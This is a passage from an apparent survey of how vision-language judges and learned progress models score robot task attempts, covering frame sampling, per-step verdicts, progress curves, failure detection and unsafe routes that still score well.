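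However, most of the spoiled captions, 101 of 161, had a different cause. The video showed so much detail that the model named the object too specifically, for instance by its brand, and the caption no longer matched the plain wording of the reference. Recognising the brand wouldn't make a model worse at judging whether a task succeeded. Without those cases, the video would have corrected more captions than it spoiled, so the experiment is weaker evidence against using video for judging than the totals suggest.

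Video helped most where motion was the main clue. The share of acceptable captions rose from 45% to 73% for pouring and from 48% to 61% for turning something on or off. For instructions like these, the savings from using still frames may not justify the worse captions.

Choghari and colleagues also tried to choose better frames, for example by picking those with the most movement, but none of their methods did better than spacing the frames evenly. The frames with the most movement often show an arm swinging through empty space, whereas grasping and releasing an object involve little movement.

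Extra camera views can mislead a judge too. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye et al., 2026) tested robot policies inside a video generator that predicts what the cameras would record. GPT-4o then scored each 30-second video from one frame per second. The resulting ranking of eight policies had a correlation of 0.970 with a ranking from real robots when only the two fixed cameras counted towards success, but 0.862 when the wrist camera counted as well. The generator made most of its mistakes in the fast-moving wrist view, so the extra evidence was partly false. A real robot's wrist camera records genuine footage, so the result may not carry over.

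The scoring guide in *RoboWorld* forbids judging success from a single frame. The judge has to check neighbouring frames to confirm that the goal state lasts. This is a good safeguard against fleeting success, but the system weakens it over longer periods by scoring the first and second 15 seconds separately and keeping the higher score. A cube that stays stacked for five seconds and falls later can still count as a success. VLMeg carries the same risk because it chooses the frame that looks most like success.

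A judge given many frames can still be inaccurate. In *OSCAR*, GPT-5, an older model, received 32 frames per clip and still missed about a third of the successes. Its balanced accuracy was 78%, about the same as the 79.1% that GPT-6.1 Sol scored with four frames on the unfamiliar robots in Chen's test. The two tests used different episodes, so this comparison doesn't measure how much the models have improved.

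### What ten frames miss

Suppose a robot brushes against a glass for 0.2 seconds during a 30-second episode, and the glass stays where it was. The contact is equally likely to start at any time from 0 to 29.8 seconds. A judge receives ten evenly spaced frames, including the first and the last, so the frames are about 3.3 seconds apart.

The first and last frames sit at the very edges of the episode and are almost certain to miss the contact. Each of the other eight catches it if it starts within the preceding 0.2 seconds. The chance that any frame shows it is

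8 × 0.2 / 29.8 = 5.4%

The judge therefore has no picture of the contact in about 95 episodes out of 100.

| Evenly spaced frames | Time between frames | Chance that a frame shows the contact |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 s | 1.3% |
| 10 | 3.3 s | 5.4% |
| 32 | 0.97 s | 20% |
| 151 | 0.2 s | 100% |

Even a frame taken at the right moment may not show whether the gripper touched a glass or passed in front of it, because the two look much alike. Using 151 frames would also give the judge a much longer input, and Qwen3-VL-8B did worse with longer inputs.

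These gaps hardly matter for judging completion, because a mug in a cabinet normally stays there, and anything that lasts longer than 3.3 seconds appears in at least one of the ten frames. Almost all the tests in this section measured only completion, so a high score is no evidence that a judge would notice a brief contact. Chen warns that sparse frames can miss a spill or a touch, and that neither a low error rate nor a confident answer makes RoboJev a safety monitor.

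A laboratory that cares about both the outcome and contact along the way can check them separately. A VLM can judge from a few well-chosen frames whether the mug is in the cabinet, while a monitor checks for contact at every step. A force sensor is preferable for the monitor because it takes many readings in 0.2 seconds and doesn't depend on the camera's view.

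## Subgoals and progress scores

A force sensor can detect that the robot touched a glass, but it doesn't show how far the robot got with the mug. To find that out, researchers judge intermediate states as well as the last one. A judge can list which steps of the task the robot completed, or give a progress score, which estimates how far the task has advanced at a given point in the episode. Both methods help locate where an attempt went wrong and can distinguish some episodes that end alike. But progress usually means closeness to the goal, so a high score is weak evidence of safety.

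### One verdict per step

ElMallah, Chhajer and Lee (2025), in *Score the Steps, Not Just the Goal*, propose replacing the single verdict with a list of yes-or-no results. For a task with n subgoals in order, each episode gets

y = (y_1, y_2, …, y_n)

where y_k is 1 if the robot completed step k and 0 if it didn't. The usual verdict on the whole task is the smallest number in the list, since one failed step is enough to make it 0.

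One example task is to pour water from a cup into a bowl. Suppose two attempts both end with a full cup standing beside an empty bowl. In one, the gripper missed the cup and never lifted it. In the other, the robot held the cup over the bowl, didn't tilt it far enough and put it back.

| Attempt | Pick up cup | Hold over bowl | Pour | Put cup down | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper misses the cup | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
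| Robot doesn't tilt the cup enough | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A judge with only the final image could correctly fail both attempts, but the laboratory wouldn't learn from that verdict whether to work on grasping or pouring. The judge might also credit both robots with putting the cup down, because the cup is on the table in both images.

ElMallah and colleagues cite a real case in which a policy had to pick up spatulas, flip a pancake and put it on a plate. The policy completed the first two steps in every attempt but the whole task in only 17% of them. All the failures therefore happened in the last step, and more practice at flipping would not have helped.

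StepEval would give a VLM the list of subgoals and the recorded images, and ask which steps the robot achieved. It is a design proposal, so its accuracy is still unknown. Even if a VLM judged each step correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all four answers about the water right in only 81% of episodes, and a list of eight right in 66%. Real errors are probably linked, since a VLM that misses a failed grasp may also misjudge the steps that depend on it.

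A fixed list can also penalise a robot for skipping an unnecessary step, and it doesn't record how a step went. A robot that drops the cup, picks it up again and then pours gets four 1s, the same as a robot that never dropped it.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFailAtlas*, turn the list into a score that can fall. They divide a task into P phases, each with its own steps, and compute

progress at time t = (1 / P) × sum over phases of (completed steps that still hold / all steps in the phase)

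Suppose opening a microwave has two phases with two steps each: reach and grip the handle, then unlatch and pull the door. A robot that has gripped the handle has a progress score of ½ × (2/2 + 0/2) = 0.5. If its grip slips, the score falls to 0.25. Waiting or moving an empty hand does not raise the score.

### How Robometer learns to score progress

Most progress models learn from video and need a label for every frame. For a successful demonstration with T frames, a program can simply use the time:

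p_t = t / T

One way to score progress is by how much of the video has elapsed, so the frame halfway through gets 0.5. This takes little work, but the score still rises while a robot pauses for five seconds. The method also doesn't work for failures, because there is no obvious score for the frames of a fumbled grasp.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, therefore add a second kind of training. Their model learns to predict frame labels from successful demonstrations, and it also learns to pick which of two videos better matches an instruction. Some pairs show a success and a failure at the same task, so the failure doesn't need a numerical label. Others show two different tasks, only one of which matches the instruction. The team also pairs normal demonstrations with versions in which part of the video plays backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work.

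Each video in a pair has eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue. A frame's score depends only on that frame and earlier ones, so a robot can receive it while still working. The training data include more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot.

To measure what the comparisons add, Liang and colleagues tested versions of the model on recordings from three institutions that had supplied none of the training data. Both correlations in the table are on a scale from −1 to 1.

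| Training | Correlation of score with time in successes | Correct ordering of failed, partial and successful attempts | Average final score of successes minus failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The first column hardly changes. With frame labels alone, the model already produced rising scores for successful episodes, but its final scores for failures were almost as high. A score based only on elapsed time would correlate perfectly with time without using any information about the task, so a rising curve on a success is weak evidence that a judge can recognise a failure.

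### Drops and plateaus

In one recording, a robot carries a marker towards a pen holder and drops it. Robometer's score rises as the marker approaches the holder and falls sharply at the drop. The curve shows roughly when the mistake happened. It also shows that the robot had nearly finished, which the final frame alone might not show.

Another warning sign is a plateau, where the robot keeps moving but its score levels off or swings up and down without reaching completion. This happens when the robot hovers over an object or repeats a movement that doesn't work.

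Liang and colleagues used such patterns to detect failures in 100 recordings of a Franka arm, 70 of which showed failures. Half the failures were irreversible, such as drops and spills, and in the other half the robot stalled or stopped too soon. Robometer's average F1 score over seven tasks was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward-4B, another reward model, and 0.33 for GPT-5 mini, an older general model. The measure penalised false alarms heavily, and VLAC, which flagged failures very often, scored only 0.16. Robometer's lowest score was 0.58, for towel folding.

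Neither pattern proves that something went wrong. An arm passing in front of the marker may briefly lower the score, and a robot correctly waiting for a pan to heat up may show a long plateau. A plateau also takes time to recognise, so it is more useful for stopping a hopeless attempt than for preventing a sudden accident.

### Two curves that both end at 1.0

Suppose two robots put a cup on a shelf. One works steadily, and the other drops the cup on the counter and picks it up again. A progress model scores them every five seconds:

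| Time | Steady robot | Robot that drops the cup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 | 0 |
| 5 s | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 s | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 15 s | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 20 s | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Both final images could show the same cup in the same place. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (a PRM is a process reward model, which scores intermediate states) provides several measures that separate the curves. One is the efficiency of the path. When the score ends above where it began,

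efficiency = final score × (final score − first score) / sum of all rises and falls

The steady robot gets 1 × 1 / 1 = 1, and the one that dropped the cup gets 1 × 1 / (0.50 + 0.25 + 0.50 + 0.75) = 0.5. A second measure averages how far the score is below its best value so far. It is 0 for the steady robot and (0.75 − 0.25) / 5 = 0.1 for the other.

That average also distinguishes a brief setback from a lasting one. It is 0.2 for scores of 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0.6 for scores of 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. But both episodes get full marks on two other measures in the same system, the highest score and the furthest milestone reached, because those measures use the best moment. Like VLMeg, they could count a cube that was stacked only for a moment as a success.

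*PRM-as-a-Judge* used these measures to compare five policies on simulated two-armed tasks, with 50 episodes for each policy and task. In the microphone handover task, Diffusion Policy's successful episodes had an average efficiency of 94.9 out of 100, compared with 88.4 for π0 and 84.5 for RDT. But Diffusion Policy completed the task in only 44% of episodes, while π0 completed it in 98% and RDT in all of them. Diffusion Policy seems to have succeeded mainly when nothing went wrong and recovered poorly when something did, so its average efficiency is high partly because its messier attempts failed and weren't counted.

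The scores were more useful for telling failures apart. On ranking coloured blocks, π0 finished 8% of episodes and OpenVLA-OFT finished none. The gap was wider for partial progress, with π0 getting three quarters of the way in 40% of its episodes and OpenVLA-OFT in only 6%. All these figures, including the completion rates, depend on the scores of one progress model, Robo-Dopamine.

### A single score from 1 to 5

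Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, keep one verdict at the end of the episode but give it five levels. The judge receives the instruction and the whole video and applies this scale:

1. The final state shows no change that matters to the goal.
2. It shows a small but insufficient change.
3. It shows good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet.
4. It is nearly right and misses one minor requirement.
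5. It satisfies every requirement.

The extra levels distinguish near misses from attempts that achieved nothing. But every level describes the final state, so both robots with the cup would still get a 5.

The reason for using levels was practical. On three simulated tasks, policies trained with a learned progress score improved almost as quickly as those trained with the simulator's success signal, while policies trained with a learned yes-or-no verdict did clearly worse. Five levels worked about as well as a continuous score and are easier for people to label consistently.

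Most of the available recordings showed successes, so the team created failures from them by cutting some videos short and giving others a different instruction. For example, they relabeled a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot as a partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf. Without these changes, the average error of their 4-billion-parameter model rose from 0.845 to 1.450 levels.

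A person checked the label of each of the benchmark's 2,831 episodes. Among 22 models, RoboReward-8B had the lowest average error, 0.665 levels, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.691 and GPT-5 at 0.811. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robot work, was at 0.906. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any of these.

An average error of 0.665 could mean that a judge is one level off in two thirds of episodes, or that it is correct in five sixths of them and gives a 5 instead of a 1 in the rest. The second judge would be a much more dangerous source of reward, although the benchmark's main number is the same for both.

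Lee and colleagues also trained policies on a physical robot arm with each kind of reward, then ran 20 trials per task:

| Source of reward | Toy monkey moved onto a towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

They published three of the Gemini model's misjudgments to help explain the gap. In one, the robot missed the handle and left the drawer closed, but the model gave it 5 out of 5. In another, the robot opened the drawer and got a 2. In the third, the robot was still holding the monkey above the towel, and the model gave it a 5.

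When the team asked the same model to describe the videos, it described fingers closing around the handle in the first and the monkey being placed on the towel in the third. Its description of the successful attempt stopped with the gripper ready to grasp. The model seems to have filled in how such a task usually goes. The outcome depended on the end state in all three cases, and the model got it wrong even with the full video.

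### Why closeness to a goal image is a poor measure of progress

A simpler way to score progress would be to compare each frame with a picture of the finished task. *PRM-as-a-Judge* argues against this, saying that similar progress doesn't always look similar.

Suppose the task is to lift a block, and the robot may hold it with its wrist turned either way. Both end states are successes, but they produce different images, so at most one closely matches the reference picture. If progress is scored by that match, the other end state is rated as unfinished. Symmetrical objects and large target areas cause the same problem. PROVE's trouble with goal images is consistent with this explanation.

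During insertion, a score that relies on recognising the peg can fall as the task advances, because less of the peg remains in view as it enters the hole. This is less of a problem when the score compares the image with a reference picture of the fully inserted peg, since the peg is hidden there too. Even then, the image may hardly change over the last few millimetres, which often decide success.

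The argument also covers judges that compare two frames at a time. Such a judge might estimate a gain of 0.3 from frame A to B and 0.3 from B to C, but only 0.4 from A to C. The total then depends on how many frames someone samples. Giving each state a single score Φ avoids this, because

gain from A to C = Φ(C) − Φ(A) = [Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)]

This makes the scores consistent with one another, but not necessarily correct. The same is true of any fixed score per frame, such as similarity to a goal image. The accuracy of progress models therefore has to be tested.

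RoboPulse, the test in *PRM-as-a-Judge*, has 1,800 pairs of moments from 816 tasks. The judge has to say whether the second moment is closer to completion than the first, and random guessing scores 0.50. A change counts as small if it covers at most a third of the remaining task or undoes at most a third of the work already done.

| Judge | All pairs | Small changes |
|---|---|---|
| Robo-Dopamine (progress model) | 0.83 | 0.80 |
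| GVL | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| VLAC (progress model) | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| CLIP, image compared with image | 0.57–0.59 | 0.54–0.56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

CLIP, an early model that measures the similarity of images and text, did little better than guessing, as expected from the argument. Newer measures of similarity might still do better. Some of the people who built the benchmark also built Robo-Dopamine, and the benchmark uses that model's way of measuring changes, so the size of Robo-Dopamine's lead needs to be confirmed on other tests.

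RoboPulse also provides little evidence about real mistakes. It includes only stretches in which the task advanced, and it gives later frames higher labels. A "regression" in this test is therefore an earlier frame presented after a later one, which looks different from a real mistake such as dropping a cup.

### Learning from mistakes and recoveries

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) released the ReSTEP dataset in October with *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*. It contains 3,156 episodes of a robot handling parcels and scanning medicine bottles, and 263 of them include real mistakes, such as dropping a bottle or grasping nothing. Every episode ends in success, so a judge that sees only the final image could correctly pass them all but would miss the mistakes.

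People marked the stages of each task and the frames in which something went wrong. A program then turns the marks into progress labels. Suppose a stage runs from 0.25 to 0.50 over 100 frames, and a mistake lasts from frame 40 to frame 60:

- Up to frame 40, progress rises by 0.0025 per frame and reaches 0.35.
- During the mistake, it falls at the same rate, to 0.30.
- Over the last 40 frames, it rises by (0.50 − 0.30) / 40 = 0.005 per frame, so that the stage still ends at 0.50.

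The score never falls faster than it rose beforehand, and it can't go below zero. This gives a model real mistakes to learn from, but the size of the drop reflects how long the mistake lasted, not how much work it undid. A dropped bottle and an empty grasp lower the score by the same amount if they happen at the same point and last equally long.

The team's model, REMORA, keeps a small memory of earlier frames because different stages can look alike. At each moment it estimates how likely each level of progress is, then chooses the plausible level closest to its previous estimate. It doesn't average the levels because if 0.2 and 0.8 were both plausible, the average would be 0.5, which is probably wrong.

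On the bottle task, where 25 of 120 test episodes contained mistakes, REMORA's average error was 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. Taking the middle of the distribution at each frame instead gave an error of 0.060. SARM, an earlier model that the team trained on the same labels, had an error of 0.035 and put moments in the right order slightly more often (a rank correlation of 0.978 against 0.959). REMORA's main advantage was a much smoother curve. The parcel test provides almost no evidence about mistakes, because only one of its 196 episodes had any.

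Wang and colleagues also point out a flaw in the usual way of evaluating judges by how well their progress scores correlate with time, which the Robometer tests used for successful episodes. If a judge correctly lowers its score when the robot drops a bottle, its scores correlate less well with time. On recordings with mistakes, this measure therefore favours judges that miss them.

*RoboFailAtlas* (Zhao et al., November 2026) contains 124,354 simulated episodes, more than two thirds of them unsuccessful. For 29,500 episodes, it records when each failure happened, what kind it was, which requirement remained unmet and whether the robot recovered. Of the 8,988 successes in this group, 379 (4.2%) included a local failure such as a slipped grip. Gemini's initial annotations agreed with a human reference in 82.2% of cases, while two people agreed with each other in 92.5%.

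These records can show where a failure began, not just that it occurred. ViFailback, another 2026 system, similarly diagnoses failures visually and offers guidance on correcting them. The starting point matters because the last frame often shows a consequence of the failure. If a robot arrives at a shelf with an empty gripper, the frame to study is the earlier one where its grip began to slip.

Mistakes need separate treatment in rewards too. A common reward is the change in progress at each step, but over an episode the changes add up to

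(A_1 − A_0) + (A_2 − A_1) + … + (A_T − A_(T−1)) = A_T − A_0

where A_t is the progress at step t. Everything in the middle cancels. The robot that dropped the cup and the steady robot both get a total of 1.0, unless the training gives later rewards less weight. A reward built from a detailed progress curve can therefore end up depending only on where the curve starts and ends.

Zhao and colleagues add penalties for the failures their model recognises, so a slip costs something even if the robot recovers. They trained policies on five simulated tasks:

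| Reward | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None (policy before this training) | 38.0% |
| Simulator's success signal | 40.8% |
| Learned progress and success | 40.0% |
| Learned progress and success, with failure penalties | 50.6% |

Progress alone did no better than the plain success signal, but the penalties came with a gain of about ten percentage points. The last two rewards used separately trained models, so the penalties may not explain the whole difference. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (June 2026) also reports that a more attentive critic raised success by 11% on real tasks and 5.9% in simulation.

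Progress models can lose accuracy in new settings. On the *RoboFailAtlas* test episodes, the released version of Robometer separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.748. RoboReward-8B, the best model on its own benchmark, scored 0.518, barely above chance. The model that Zhao and colleagues trained on similar episodes reached 0.995. The purpose-built detectors in FailBench also lost accuracy in new settings, so a laboratory should test a progress model on its own recordings before relying on it.

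### A perfect score for an unsafe route

Process scores reveal slips, stalls and recoveries that a final image hides. They don't solve the problem of unsafe successes, because the shortest way to the goal can be dangerous.

The robot that has to carry a dumbbell past a pair of glasses can go over them or around them. If it goes straight over, its progress scores might be 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.0, for an efficiency of 1. If it goes around, it moves away from the target for a while, so its scores might be 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.40, 0.70 and 1.0, for an efficiency of 1 / 1.2 = 0.83. The safe route gets the lower efficiency because the detour counts as lost progress.

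Progress scores can count preparation as stagnation. A robot that first takes a bottle off a can makes no progress towards "the can is on the plate" until it picks up the can. If its scores are 0, 0, 0, 0.5 and 1.0, two of the four steps between them count as stagnation. A robot that grabs the can and lets the bottle fall has no such delay.

*PRM-as-a-Judge* acknowledges that policies can have similar progress curves but differ in their collisions and safety. Robometer has no direct information about contact force or how firm a grasp is, and Liang and colleagues didn't train it to predict dangerous states. They suggest adding a separate output trained on safety labels.

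Progress scores can still make a robot safer when accidents interfere with the task. In one experiment on a physical Franka arm, training with Robometer's scores raised success from 20% to 85% in 45 minutes or less, and the policy learned to avoid some of its earlier collisions. A robot that gets stuck against an obstacle loses progress, so the score discourages the collision. But the score does not penalize moving a dumbbell over the glasses without touching them. The wrong-drawer tests by Luo and colleagues also suggest that training with the same scores can reinforce mistakes.

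Subgoals can catch some of what the final image doesn't show. If a laboratory adds "move the bottle aside" before "lift the can", a robot that skips that step fails the subgoal. This works for hazards that the robot should deal with at a particular point, but "stay clear of the glasses" has to hold throughout the move, so it needs a monitor.

*Eval-Actions* (2026) grades the quality of the execution as well as its result. That is closer to what someone choosing a household robot wants to know, since a jerky movement and a smooth one can leave the mug in the same place. But a smooth movement can still be unsafe. If a robot carries the dumbbell smoothly over the glasses, a grade that averages several qualities could still be high, so the laboratory would need to report the broken rule separately.
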